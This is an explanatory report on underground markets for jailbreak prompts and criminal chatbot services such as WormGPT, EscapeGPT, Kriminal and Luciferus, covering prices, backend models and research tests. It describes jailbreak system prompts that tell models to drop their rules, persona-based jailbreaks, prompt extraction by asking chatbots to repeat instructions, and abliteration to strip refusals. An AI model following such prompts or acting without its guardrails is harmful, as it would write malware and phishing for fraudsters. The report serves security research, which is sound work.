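# Underground markets for jailbreak prompts and malicious LLM services

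## What is sold and how large the trade is

Underground markets for jailbreak prompts and malicious LLM services operate on hacking forums, Telegram channels, dark-web markets and ordinary websites. Sellers there offer ways to get forbidden answers out of AI chatbots. An LLM, or large language model, is a program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that is trained on vast amounts of text and writes text in answer to a request. Buyers mostly want phishing emails, scam web pages and malicious code, which the big AI companies try to stop their models from writing. Chatbots aimed at criminals began to appear on underground forums around June 2023, some seven months after ChatGPT's release, according to *Hype vs. Reality*, an early survey by the security company Trend Micro.

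### Basic terms

When a person types a question into a chatbot, software passes it to a model, usually after adding a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that the model reads first. Training and filters, called guardrails, make the model refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak prompt is text written to make a model answer requests that its guardrails would otherwise block, for example by having it play a character who has no rules.

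Anyone can build a service on another company's model. Providers, the companies that make or serve models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They sell access through an API, a paid connection through which software sends requests to the model. Each request includes an API key, which identifies the paying account. A wrapper is a service that passes requests to someone else's model. The model that produces the answers is the wrapper's backend model, whatever the service is called. Many lawful products are wrappers. A criminal AI service is a chatbot or similar tool that its seller advertises for fraud, hacking or other crime.

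Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model without going through a provider or asking permission, because its maker publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produced. One common alteration is to train the model to stop refusing requests. A model that lacks guardrails is called uncensored, whether its maker left them out or somebody removed them later.

### Four kinds of goods

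The simplest product is a jailbreak prompt, sold alone or in a pack. The buyer pastes it into an ordinary chatbot and does the rest of the work.

Most of the branded criminal chatbots seem to be wrappers around commercial models, though their advertisements often hide this. *Back to the Hype*, by the Trend Micro researchers Ciancaglini and Sancho (2024), examines BlackhatGPT, whose seller presented it as a new criminal model and published videos of it writing malicious code. The researchers opened a web address visible in one video and found a user interface that sent a jailbreak prompt to OpenAI's API. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a survey by the security company Rapid7, also concludes that most offerings do not appear to use original models.

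A seller can also host an uncensored model and charge for access to it. No outside provider can then close the seller's account, but the seller has to pay for the computers. Cisco Talos, the research arm of the network company Cisco, judged that limited resources made uncensored models a poor option for many criminals. But ReliaQuest, which monitors criminal forums, found whole threads that rank uncensored models, and concluded that many users want the least restrictive model that is good enough and cheap enough for the task. An advertisement for an uncensored model is weak evidence that the model exists. The seller of Xanthorox asked $300 a month for a model that supposedly ran on the seller's own machines, but Ciancaglini and Sancho, in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, found strong signs that it passed requests to one or more mainstream models from providers such as Google.

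Sellers also offer access to genuine commercial models through stolen accounts, accounts that automated services register in bulk, and hijacked API keys. Stolen ChatGPT accounts start at 10 cents, according to a talk by Cynthia Kaiser of the anti-ransomware company Halcyon, reported by Muncaster (2026) in *Infosecurity Europe*. An account leaves the guardrails in place, but it lets the buyer use a capable model under another person's name and at that person's expense. Rapid7 points out that it may also contain the owner's uploaded files, source code and customer data. A hijacked key could also be used to run a wrapper, since the wrapper's seller needs some account to send requests from, though this is an inference from how wrappers work.

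### The steps of a sale

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an Indiana University Bloomington study of 212 malicious services and projects from 2023, gives the fullest account of how a sale works. "Malla" is the researchers' short name for a malicious application built on a language model. The seller first builds the service, either by writing a jailbreak prompt that works on a commercial model's API or by taking an uncensored model, and puts an interface in front of it. The researchers assume that the seller has no special privileges, only the abilities of an ordinary user. Most sellers steered an existing model with prompts instead of training it further, because training costs money and needs suitable data.

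Some sellers then host the service on their own website. Others use a platform such as Quora's Poe, which lets any member publish a custom chatbot and supplies the interface and the connection to the model.

Sellers advertise on underground forums and markets. A typical listing gives the service's name, its price, what it can produce, screenshots of prompts and answers, contact details and a link to the shop. A few sellers give out a free copy, called a voucher copy, so that prospective customers can test the product.

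Buyers who follow the link pay before they get access, often in cryptocurrency. Eight of the fourteen commercial services in the study charged by the month. One charged 78 cents for 50 messages, and two accepted the internal tokens of Hack Forums, a large hacking forum. Some sellers took the money and delivered nothing. By 2026 much of the selling was automated. Kaiser used the term "unmanned storefronts" for Telegram bots that handle orders, notifications and customer service. The price range had also widened. Rapid7 found entry-level memberships for a few dozen dollars and professional-grade systems for thousands, but warned that these prices are only a rough guide because takedowns, fraud and rebranding keep them unstable.

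Finally, the buyer types a request into the seller's page or sends it through the seller's own API. If the service is a wrapper, its software adds the jailbreak prompt to the request and forwards both to the provider under an API key that the seller controls. The answer comes back by the same route. It can again be inferred from this design that the provider sees the seller's account but not the buyer's, and that closing the account can cut off every customer at once.

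### Why prompts are free and services are not

Many jailbreak prompts are free, probably because the first buyer can repost the text within a minute and the seller can't take it back. In 2023 Trend Micro described a public website where visitors voted jailbreak prompts up or down. The security company Sophos examined four criminal forums and found that a significant number of the posts about language models dealt with jailbreaks. Some of these jailbreaks were copied from elsewhere, including one that was already famous.

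Prompts also stop working over time, because providers look for them and change their models to block them. Forum members then write new ones. ReliaQuest quotes a forum user who complained that the censorship of GPT models "gets stronger and stronger with each update". Prompts that circulate freely probably stop working sooner, because providers' staff can read them too.

Some sellers offer jailbreaking as a paid service, which Ciancaglini and Sancho named "jailbreak-as-a-service" in 2024. The customer gets an anonymised connection to a legitimate model, usually ChatGPT, with a promise of full privacy and a jailbreak prompt that the seller guarantees to work and keeps up to date. Advertisements for EscapeGPT and LoopGPT openly described the product as a working jailbreak of an existing model. On this account, the customer pays for maintenance of the prompt and for anonymity. The prompt needs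 maintenance as long as providers keep changing their models. Anonymity appeals to criminals who fear that a provider could trace them if they used ChatGPT directly, but they have to trust the seller's promise of privacy because every request passes through the seller.

Ciancaglini and Sancho say that sellers rent a model instead of building one because training a competitive model takes computing power, data and expertise that few criminals have. A jailbreak lets them use a model that a legitimate company has already paid to train. At the end of 2025, the two researchers still saw no home-made models running on criminals' own infrastructure, and jailbreak-as-a-service remained the dominant form of the business.

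### What the post counts measure

The most quoted figures on the size of the trade come from the security company Kaspersky (2024). It found nearly 3,000 posts in 2023 on the dark web (sites reachable only through anonymising software) that discussed using ChatGPT and other language models for illegal activities. The discussion peaked in March and continued for the rest of the year. Kaspersky found another 3,000 posts, on the dark web and in Telegram channels, that offered stolen or mass-registered ChatGPT accounts.

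Both numbers count posts, not sales. The British version of the announcement, Kaspersky's *Cybercrime AI experimentation in the dark web* (2024), describes the first group more broadly, as including posts "talking about tools that rely on AI technologies". In such a total, a question, a boast, a news link and an advertisement would each count as one post. The posts about accounts are more closely related to trade, but Kaspersky noted that some of them appeared repeatedly across channels, and one post may offer a single account or thousands.

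The timing of the posts also suggests that they are a poor measure of trade. Talk peaked in March 2023, but of the twelve commercial services to which Lin and colleagues assign a release date, none came out before April and ten came out in July or August. Their search gives a better idea of how much talk surrounds each product. Using 145 keywords related to language models, they collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. Only 25 of those listings, fewer than two in a thousand, advertised a malicious service, and together they covered 14 services. The rest of the 212 items in the study were projects their makers had released publicly.

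Even a genuine advertisement may be for a product that does not exist. Kaspersky found websites that used the name of WormGPT, the best-known criminal chatbot of 2023, and looked like phishing pages. They promised a trial version but gave access only after payment, according to a Kaspersky release carried by Zawya. Sophos' *AI in the underground* also cautions that many of the claims it collected from forum members about their own work remain unvalidated.

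Halcyon's figures are newer and show much faster growth. Kaiser's team analysed 4,000 entries, 77 Telegram channels, 20 dark-web forums and five specialised markets, and found that posts mentioning AI-powered crime tools rose from 38 in December to 1,486 in February, a 39-fold increase. New products may explain part of the rise, but so may a burst of discussion or repeated posts from a few busy channels. The total also includes voice-cloning and other tools that have little to do with jailbreaks, although Kaiser reported that jailbroken and stolen AI services made up most of what was on offer.

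Counts of paying customers are much rarer than counts of posts, and the only recent one is small. Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, and ITMO University in St Petersburg studied the leaked source code of one service. It had more than 4,000 registered users, about 200 of whom had paid, according to Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026). One service can't represent the whole market, but the fact that only about one in twenty of its registered users paid suggests that counts of posts can overstate sales.

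### Growth and consolidation

On 27 November 2026 the Russian company RED Security announced that advertisements for AI tools for attacks and fraud had risen about fivefold in a year, as reported in CNews' *RED Security* (2026). Its analysts had reviewed more than 700,000 advertisements on underground forums, not all of them for AI tools, dated from October 2025 to October 2026. The rise seems to conflict with an earlier finding by Trend Micro's researchers. At the end of 2025 they found that the market for criminal chatbots had begun to consolidate around a handful of established sellers, and that new brands had stopped appearing every week.

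Both can be true, because one company counted advertisements and the other looked at sellers. A few lasting sellers can produce many advertisements. Kaiser described the same service keeping a website, a Telegram bot, a Telegram channel and a forum thread, so that each can replace the others after a takedown. Short-lived imitators add more advertisements, which stay on the forum after the brand disappears. In a summary of Trend Micro's findings, SecurityBrief notes that many "uncensored" tools vanish quickly, while the sellers who last concentrate on getting past the restrictions of mainstream platforms.

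The two companies also defined the market differently. *Дипфейки и джейлбрейк* (Третьяк, 2026) reports that deepfakes (synthetic video and voices) were the largest category in RED Security's data, at 25% of advertisements, followed by jailbreak prompts at 22%. Trend Micro's remark about consolidation concerned only chatbots. The periods also differ, since most of RED Security's year fell after Trend Micro had made its assessment. Третьяк calls the fivefold rise a rise in demand, but advertisements show only that people hope to sell.

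CNews' *Red Security* (2026) covers another RED Security announcement, from three days earlier, which reported that supply had moved from loose prompts and unlocking instructions to ready-made services. Advertisements for complete services had tripled in a year and now made up 34% of posts on AI-assisted attacks and fraud. This is hard to reconcile with the fivefold growth in the total. If both announcements described the same body of posts, complete services would have accounted for about 57% of it a year earlier, and their share would have fallen since. The two figures presumably rest on different counts, which is a reason not to combine them.

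Trend Micro's wording also overstates how certain it is that the market has settled. In June 2026, Rapid7 still called it volatile and full of opportunistic rebrands. Counting the distinct sellers on the same forums and measuring how long each stayed in business would answer the question better than advertisements can.

Apart from the Indiana study, nearly all these counts come from companies that sell security products. Kaspersky, Trend Micro, RED Security, Rapid7 and Halcyon all stand to gain when the threat looks large, and outsiders cannot easily repeat counts drawn from a company's private collection of forum posts. Even so, Trend Micro's researchers wrote in 2024 that criminals lagged behind legitimate businesses in adopting AI, and Kaspersky's analyst Alisa Kulishenko, presenting the 2023 counts, thought it unlikely that chatbots would transform cyberattacks that year.

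## WormGPT and the other services of 2023

WormGPT differed from most other criminal chatbots of 2023 because its developer seems to have trained a model for it. According to Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here*, the developer took GPT-J, an open-weight model, and trained it on malware code, phishing templates and compromised business emails. WormGPT went on sale through Telegram in June 2023 for $70 to $5,600, depending on the version and level of access. Ciancaglini and Sancho wrote that, of the criminal offerings they had found in 2023, only WormGPT looked like a real language model trained on malicious data.

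In *Meet the Brains Behind the Malware-Friendly AI Chat Service ‘WormGPT’* (August 2023), the journalist Brian Krebs identified the developer as Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer. By then Morais had started to limit what customers could do, because some were trying to make ransomware and phishing scams. He said the service was slowly becoming "a more controlled environment". He also told Krebs that other coders did most of the work and that roughly 200 customers had paid. WormGPT later announced that it was closing because of media pressure.

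WormGPT is one of the 14 commercial services in the Indiana University study, but the researchers could not get a copy of it, so their test results cover only its competitors.

### How the researchers found and obtained the services

Lin and colleagues filtered their 13,353 listings with GPT-4, then checked the text and images by hand to identify 25 relevant advertisements. The 25 came from five of the nine markets and forums, and a single seller had posted 11 of them.

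The researchers asked each seller for a free copy before trying to buy one, under rules agreed with their university's ethics board. They obtained nine of the 14 services, two for free and seven by paying.

The other 198 items in the study were public projects, custom chatbots that members had published on Poe and FlowGPT, a similar website. The researchers searched both sites with 73 keywords, found 749 chatbots, and kept 571 that a text classifier had flagged based on their titles, descriptions or visible prompts. They then asked each chatbot for malicious code, phishing emails and scam pages, sending every request three times. A chatbot counted as malicious if at least one of the three answers was usable. The researchers counted 125 malicious chatbots on Poe and 73 on FlowGPT.

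This is a fairly low bar, and the classifier was a general one for "not safe for work" text, so some of the 198 may be jailbroken chatbots whose makers had no criminal purpose. The FlowGPT projects averaged 10,603 uses each, compared with 3,846 for 100 popular ordinary chatbots that the researchers picked by hand, but these totals don't measure how many people wanted help with a crime.

### Prices

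The table gives the prices of ten services. For the seven that the researchers obtained, it also gives the backend models and how often their answers to coding requests contained code that compiled. Code compiles when the software that prepares a program to run accepts it without errors.

| Product | Price | Backend model | Answers with code that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 65% |
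| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | 21% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 57% |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 67% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 5% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 22% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 (OpenAI) | 52% |
| FraudGPT | €90 a month | unknown | not obtained |
| WormGPT | €109 a month | not tested | not obtained |
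| BLACKHATGPT | $199 a month | not tested | not obtained |
| Charybdis, a conventional worm | $399 | none | not applicable |

The researchers included Charybdis, a self-spreading malicious program sold on underground forums, to show that the chatbots were cheap. The comparison is loose because Charybdis is a finished program, while a chatbot subscriber pays for attempts at writing one. Two months of BLACKHATGPT would also have cost about as much as Charybdis.

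Lin and colleagues also suggest that services built on jailbreak prompts tended to cost less than services built on specially trained models. CodeGPT and MakerGPT, which sold for 10 Hack Forums tokens each, fit that pattern, but XXXGPT relied on a jailbreak prompt and cost $90 a month. Sellers competed on price, and EscapeGPT's seller advertised better performance than WormGPT for much less money.

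### How the researchers identified the backend models

Evil-GPT and WolfGPT came as source code, so the researchers could see which OpenAI model each one called. For services that ran on a website, they watched the traffic between their own computer and the site. EscapeGPT's traffic contained the model name GPT-3.5 and a label for a jailbreak. A copy of XXXGPT was on a hosting platform, and its model was listed on the page there.

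For DarkGPT, EscapeGPT and FreedomGPT, this evidence was suggestive but incomplete, so the researchers built a classifier, a program that guesses which model wrote a given answer. They sent each of 20 requests for malicious code to six candidate models, six times at each of 21 randomness settings, and collected 15,114 answers. They then converted the text and code of each answer into lists of numbers and trained the classifier, a neural network, on those lists.

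On answers held back from training, the classifier reached a precision and a recall of 0.87. Precision is the share of answers attributed to a model that came from that model, and recall is the share of a model's answers that the classifier attributed to it. The classifier attributed DarkGPT to Davinci-003, EscapeGPT to GPT-3.5 and FreedomGPT to Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, an altered version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2.

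A classifier of this kind always picks one of its candidates, even when the true model is not among them. A service's system prompt may also change the style of the answers enough to cause a wrong attribution. The three attributions are still fairly convincing because each agrees with what the researchers found in the traffic or in the service's description of itself.

In their conference slides, Lin and colleagues say that eight of the nine services they obtained used OpenAI models. According to their hosting pages, 174 of the 198 public projects used GPT-3.5. Of the rest, 16 used Anthropic's Claude models, six used GPT-4 and two used Pygmalion-13B, an open-weight model popular for role-play.

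### What "uncensored" means in the study

The study's "uncensored" group includes Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, which customers could reach only through OpenAI's API, as well as open-source models with minimal safety checks. Lin and colleagues put the two Davinci models in the group because WolfGPT and Evil-GPT got malicious code from them without any jailbreak prompt. Iyer's summary of the research, *Studying Underground Market for Large Language Models* (2024), misreads "uncensored" as referring only to the open-source models.

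Of the four services that the researchers traced to uncensored models, only FreedomGPT used one that anyone could download. The other three depended on OpenAI, which withdrew both Davinci models in January 2024. The study is therefore weak evidence that criminals in 2023 had moved to models outside the providers' control, and better evidence that OpenAI was still selling access to older models with few guardrails.

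### The 182 jailbreak prompts

The researchers collected 182 jailbreak prompts from 200 services and projects. Three came from the source code of services, and 127 were visible on the pages of public projects. The researchers recovered the other 52 from 54 of the 55 projects that hid their prompts, by asking the chatbots to repeat their instructions. They had tested this method on 143 projects with visible prompts, where it worked 93% of the time.

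Some of what sellers charged for closely resembled material available for free. The researchers recovered enough of EscapeGPT's prompt to see that it told the model to play an evil confidant who breaks rules, and they found a similar prompt on a public website. They also tested public jailbreak prompts on GPT-3.5, kept the 96 that still worked, and compared the resulting code with code from the services.

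On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between two programs was low, at about 0.2 to 0.25 for most services, but the closest matches for MakerGPT and XXXGPT scored about 0.84. The programs in one pair differed only in their comments. These high scores are less surprising given that there were 3,908 answers to compare against and that short programs for the same task often look alike. Even so, a customer who paid $90 a month for XXXGPT could get code that a free prompt would also have produced.

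### How well the services worked

To test quality, Lin and colleagues sent every service 31 requests taken from the sellers' advertisements, three times each. Sellers presumably advertise requests that their products handle well, so the results may overstate the services' quality.

Even on these requests, the share of answers with code that compiled ranged from 5% for XXXGPT to 67% for EscapeGPT. The researchers found no clear link between price and performance. BadGPT, at $120 a month, did worse than Evil-GPT, which cost $10. The backend model does not explain the gap between XXXGPT and EscapeGPT, since both used GPT-3.5. EscapeGPT probably did better because its jailbreak prompt was much more effective at preventing refusals.

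The free projects did no worse than several paid services. On average, 26% of coding answers from the Poe projects and 30% from the FlowGPT projects compiled, although the study included only projects that gave at least one usable answer.

Two security professionals reviewed 30 programs that had compiled and passed VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. Four of the programs were harmless, and the others performed actions such as deleting files or stealing browser cookies. VirusTotal flagged almost none of the code that compiled, but antivirus products partly rely on recognising previously reported files, so new code has an advantage whether a person or a model wrote it.

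WolfGPT was best at writing phishing emails. All of its emails were readable, and two-thirds got past a spam filter, compared with at most 27% for any other service. The researchers attributed this partly to length. WolfGPT's emails averaged 67 words, against 196 for the other services, and so contained fewer of the words the filter checks for. EscapeGPT was the only service that reliably produced working phishing pages.

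#### Attacks on real software

The researchers also asked for code to exploit specific, publicly documented flaws. Two were in VICIdial, an open-source system for call centres, which the researchers installed on a test computer. The nine services produced 50 programs for these two flaws, of which 22 compiled and none worked.

Most of the 22 printed a description of the flaw or downloaded a web page about it instead of attempting the attack. Only five contained the kind of database command such an attack needs.

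A third flaw was in a Siemens device that the researchers did not have. Seventeen of the programs written for that flaw compiled. The researchers added them to the others, for a total of 39, and tried them all on WebGoat, a training platform with deliberately weak software. Seven succeeded, all from XXXGPT or BadGPT. The services could therefore write simple, general attacks but could not adapt one to a particular product.

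#### Phishing emails and human readers

Lin and colleagues then tested whether the phishing material would fool people. They recruited participants in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and got 83 valid responses. Each participant said whether each of nine emails and nine web pages was phishing. The phishing examples came either from the services and projects or from collections older than GPT-3.5. The researchers used the older collections to ensure that no chatbot had written those examples.

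Participants recognised 78% of the AI-written phishing emails and 69% of the older ones. The gap was larger for web pages, at 73% against 58%. They called more than a third of the genuine emails phishing, so they were probably more suspicious than people reading their own mail. The researchers had also removed sender addresses and web addresses, which readers normally use as clues.

Part of the difference came from the kind of scam. About 77% of the AI-written emails urgently asked for account details or similar information, compared with 30% of the older emails, which more often invited the reader to open an attachment or contact the sender. A buyer who asked for a less familiar scam might have done better with the same model.

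The researchers found no sign that criminals had used the services' output. They compared it with 71 real phishing emails and 36,343 phishing pages and found no close match. They also searched VirusTotal for earlier submissions of the same malicious code and found none. These results are weak evidence about actual use, because a model rarely produces the same output twice and 71 emails is a tiny sample.

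All of these results concern models from 2023. A wrapper can do roughly what its backend model can do, so the failures on VICIdial are very weak evidence of what a service connected to a 2026 model could do.

### How much WormGPT earned

Lin and colleagues also tried to measure how much a seller could earn. They found a bitcoin address and an ether address that WormGPT used, and counted 84 payments to them between 20 July and 12 September 2023. They valued the payments at $28,325, with $26,783 for 0.2414 bitcoin and $1,542 for 2.41 ether.

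The dollar amounts do not match the amounts of cryptocurrency. At $26,783 for 0.2414 bitcoin, one bitcoin would have cost about $111,000. Fortune's *September is often a bad month for Bitcoin* (2023) gives a price of around $30,000 from June to mid-August and $25,000 to $26,000 after that. StatMuse's *bitcoin price monthly 2023* gives a low of $24,930 and a high of $31,815 for July to September. At those prices, 0.2414 bitcoin was worth about $6,000 to $7,700.

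The ether figure is too low. Webster's *Ethereum Price in 2023* lists one ether at $1,872 on 1 August and $1,628 on 1 September, so 2.41 ether was worth roughly $3,900 to $4,500. Together the payments came to about $10,000 to $12,000, well under half the published total.

The researchers probably recorded the price of one coin instead of the value of the amount received. On 13 October 2023, the day after they stopped collecting listings, one bitcoin cost $26,745 and one ether $1,543, according to Forkast's *Weekly Market Wrap*. Both prices nearly match the dollar amounts in the study. This explanation is an inference, but the number of payments also supports the lower total. If each of the 84 payments had bought one month at €109, they would have totaled €9,156.

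On the corrected figures, WormGPT took in about $5,500 to $7,000 a month through these addresses, instead of the $15,965 the researchers report. It may have earned more elsewhere. Morais had claimed roughly 200 paying customers by early August, more than twice the number of payments the researchers counted by mid-September. Either Morais exaggerated, or many customers paid before 20 July or by other routes.

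### Payments that bought nothing

Some of WormGPT's customers may have received nothing for their money. Lin and colleagues paid in cryptocurrency on websites for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT. All three sites promised to email access automatically once the payment was confirmed, but the researchers never received it. Their seven other known purchases succeeded. The seller of DarkBERT became suspicious when the researchers asked what the product could do, and refused to sell.

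The researchers found no scam reports on the pages where the services were advertised, and several listings had good reviews. Complaints about WormGPT, FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD appeared in separate forum discussions, so even a careful buyer could easily have missed them.

The WormGPT website that took the researchers' money may not have belonged to Morais. It advertised a "v4" and was still open in June 2024, after the original project had announced its closure. Kaspersky's *Suspected phishing that mimicks WormGPT surfaces on the darknet* describes imitation sites with different designs and prices. Some accepted credit cards and bank transfers as well as the cryptocurrency that WormGPT's author had asked for. Buyers who paid by card would also have given their card details to the people running the site.

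Kaspersky suspected that these sites were fake but could not prove it. In the release carried by Zawya, its analyst Alisa Kulishenko said that the suspicion was based on indirect evidence and that it is impossible to identify malicious sites on the dark web "with absolute certainty". Sites using the WormGPT name later appeared on the ordinary web, where the security company SOCRadar found two with no verifiable connection to the original developer.

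## The models behind Kriminal, Luciferus and a leaked service

Some later chatbots with the WormGPT name worked, but they ran on well-known companies' models. Simonovich (2025), in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, examined two of them for the network security company Cato Networks. Their sellers advertised them on BreachForums, a large hacking forum, in October 2024 and February 2025. Customers used both through Telegram, where the older product's channel had about 7,500 members. On request, each chatbot wrote a phishing email and a script to collect passwords from a Windows 11 computer.

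Simonovich then used jailbreak techniques on the chatbots to learn which models they ran on. The newer one identified its model as xAI's Grok, and after a few days it output its system prompt. When Simonovich extracted the prompt again some days later, the seller had rewritten it and added instructions against revealing it. Simonovich concluded that the product was a wrapper that sent requests to Grok's API with a jailbreak in the system prompt.

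The older chatbot's system prompt mentioned "the standard Mixtral model", an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. The chatbot also gave technical details that match Mixtral's design, and Simonovich was highly confident that it ran on Mixtral. The prompt is better evidence than the technical details, because a seller has little reason to mention Mixtral in hidden instructions to a different model. Mistral had published the details, so another model could have repeated them. Simonovich also thought the seller had probably trained the model further on criminal material, but this is less certain because a system prompt alone could explain the chatbot's behaviour.

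A year later, ThreatDown, which sells security software to businesses, reached a similar conclusion about the whole market in *Cybercrime in the age of AI* (2026). It found that most criminal AI services wrap a mainstream model in a jailbreak, resell access to a legitimate API at a higher price, or take the customer's money and disappear. It called criminal models trained from scratch "vanishingly rare".

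### Kriminal

Kriminal is a chatbot website that anyone can find through Google. Its seller told members of a cybercrime network that it was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". In August 2026, ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* showed that the claim was almost certainly false.

The main evidence comes from the code that Kriminal's website sends to visitors' browsers, which anyone can read. ThreatDown found a list of suppliers in this code. Each entry linked to the page where the supplier's customers top up their credit, so the operators probably wrote the list to manage their own accounts. The entry for xAI named several versions of Grok 3 and described the company as the "primary inference engine for all chat and agent runs", meaning that its models produced most of the answers. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many models, supplied Mistral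 Large and Llama 3.3 for specialised tasks, and Tavily supplied web search.

ThreatDown also asked the chatbot to drop its persona, and it identified itself as Grok 4, built by xAI. It revealed its system prompt, which instructed the model to ignore its restrictions. This prompt is a jailbreak, which contradicts the seller's claim.

The code is stronger evidence than the chatbot's answer about its model. The operators had no obvious reason to put false suppliers in a list that contradicted their own advertising. A chatbot's answer may come from its system prompt, and models often get their own version wrong. ThreatDown itself called such answers "suggestive, not evidence". SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) therefore overstates these answers by calling them independent corroboration.

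Both pieces of evidence point to xAI, but to different versions of Grok. The operators may have moved to Grok 4 without updating their list, or the chatbot may have been wrong. Code from the browser can't settle this, because the request to xAI presumably leaves from the operators' server, where outsiders can't see it.

If the list was up to date, Kriminal's customers were mostly paying for models well over a year old. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and the Mistral and Llama models in the list date from late 2024. ThreatDown's warning that Kriminal gave criminals access to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models available, from $12.99 a month may therefore overstate the risk.

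The evidence for Claude is weaker. Kriminal offered it for long documents at 15 cents a message, but the list of suppliers had no entry for Anthropic, and ThreatDown found nothing in the code to show how the operators got access. They could have used OpenRouter, another reseller or a hijacked API key, or they could have put Claude's name on a different model. In its conclusions, ThreatDown nevertheless treats the roles of Claude and Grok as equally well established.

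#### What Kriminal's customers paid

Kriminal had a limited free tier and four paid ones. It also advertised a price of ten cents for each message Grok answered. The table compares that price with the cost of the messages included in each subscription. ThreatDown gives only approximate numbers of included messages.

| Tier | Price per month | Included messages | Price per included message | Messages that would cost the same at ten cents each |
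|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGENT | $12.99 | 200 | 6.5 cents | 130 |
| OPERATIVE | $34.99 | 600 | 5.8 cents | 350 |
| SHADOW DEV | $59.99 | 1,200 | 5.0 cents | 600 |
| GHOST | $99 | 1,800 | 5.5 cents | 990 |

A subscriber who used every message would pay 35% to 50% less than the advertised ten cents each. But an AGENT subscriber who sent 100 messages in a month would pay about 13 cents each. GHOST costs slightly more per message than SHADOW DEV, perhaps because it adds four specialised agents, including one for tracing money and one for creating false identities. Kriminal charged separately for some jobs, such as compiling a file of publicly available information about a person, which cost 55 to 90 cents.

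The cheapest subscription cost a fifth as much as EscapeGPT, which had the lowest monthly price in dollars that the Indiana University researchers recorded in 2023. MessiahGPT cost even less, at eight dollars a month, according to *ChatGPT для плохих парней* (Antipov, 2026).

Kriminal's homepage advertised more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight per user. At 10 to 15 cents each, the messages would have brought in only $1,840 to $2,760. Subscriptions may have earned more, since subscribers also pay for messages they never send. Sellers usually want to look popular, so the real numbers may have been lower. Kriminal was probably a small business when ThreatDown examined it.

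### Luciferus

The seller of Luciferus advertised it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. Sophos found the advertisement on the hacking forum Exploit on 24 August 2026 and published its findings in *Devil's advocate?*. Markovic (2026) reports in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* that the seller claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters that answered requests without moral or ethical restrictions.

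Sophos could not verify the claim about the model. It judged "with low confidence" that Luciferus used Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. In intelligence reports, low confidence usually means that the evidence is thin or open to several readings, and Markovic does not describe the evidence. The attribution to Qwen is therefore plausible but much less certain than the attribution of Kriminal to xAI. Even if the figure of 120 billion parameters is accurate, the seller may not have trained the model, because people can download models of that size.

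#### Two sets of prices

The forum advertisement offered three subscriptions, called Inquisitor, Archdevil and Prince of Darkness, for $35, $55 and $75 a month. On the Luciferus website, the tiers were Junior, Middle and Pro, at $22, $34.75 and $47.14. The advertisement also offered a private model trained on the buyer's data, at a negotiated price. The website did not mention this model. Sophos pointed out the differences but did not explain them.

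The two lists appear to describe the same three subscriptions. The cheapest falls from $35 on the forum to $22 on the website, and cutting all the forum prices by the same proportion gives $22, $34.57 and $47.14. The first and third match the website exactly, and the second would match if someone had swapped its last two digits. The seller probably applied one discount of about 37% to the whole list. This is only an inference from the arithmetic, and it does not explain why the seller left the higher prices on the forum.

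#### The malware request

Sophos asked the Junior version of Luciferus for a simple remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control someone else's computer. It returned an explanation in Russian of how such a program communicates and carries out commands, followed by source code in Python. The test supports the seller's claim that Luciferus answers requests for malware, but the researchers did not run the code, so the test did not show whether it works.

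There is some reason to doubt that the trojan code works. Cyberoo's *LLM attack workflows* reports complaints from forum users that uncensored models, including versions of Qwen, often write code that looks convincing but fails. Such code may call functions or libraries that do not exist, or it may not compile. But these complaints are anecdotes about other products, and a simple trojan is fairly easy to write. Running the trojan on an isolated computer would have given a clearer answer.

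### Why open-weight backends last longer

Sophos described Luciferus as more stable than a jailbreak because it appeared to rely on an uncensored model that the seller ran locally. Providers can block a jailbreak prompt or close the account using it.

The maker of a downloaded model cannot change or recall the seller's copy. If the model answers a request today, it will keep answering similar ones as long as the seller runs the same files with the same settings. The seller of APEX AI goes further, according to the security company Trellix, by offering software that each buyer runs independently. Those copies can keep working even if the seller disappears.

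A downloaded model, however, does not improve unless the seller replaces it with a newer open-weight one. In a study, Positive Technologies and ITMO University estimated that open-weight models catch up with closed models on hacking tasks after five to 13 months, Коммерсантъ reported. A seller who updates regularly could therefore offer roughly what the best closed models could do a year earlier.

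A seller can use an open-weight model without running it locally, since Alibaba and other companies sell access to Qwen models through APIs. If Luciferus uses one of these APIs, the company that runs the model can still close the seller's account. The advantage Sophos described depends on where the model runs as well as on which model it is.

#### How many uncensored models are available

Sellers who want an uncensored model can download one instead of making their own. In July 2026, ThreatDown searched Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models, for models whose publishers had labelled them "uncensored", "abliterated" or something similar. Abliteration is a way of removing refusals without retraining the model. Typically, someone compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, finds the pattern associated with refusing, and edits the parameters to suppress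 it.

ThreatDown found 6,644 such models, with 22 million downloads in 30 days, an average of about 3,300 per model. Publishers added 672 of them in the last quarter of 2025 and 1,994 in the second quarter of 2026, about three times as many. Monthly additions peaked at 822 in April and were 611 in June.

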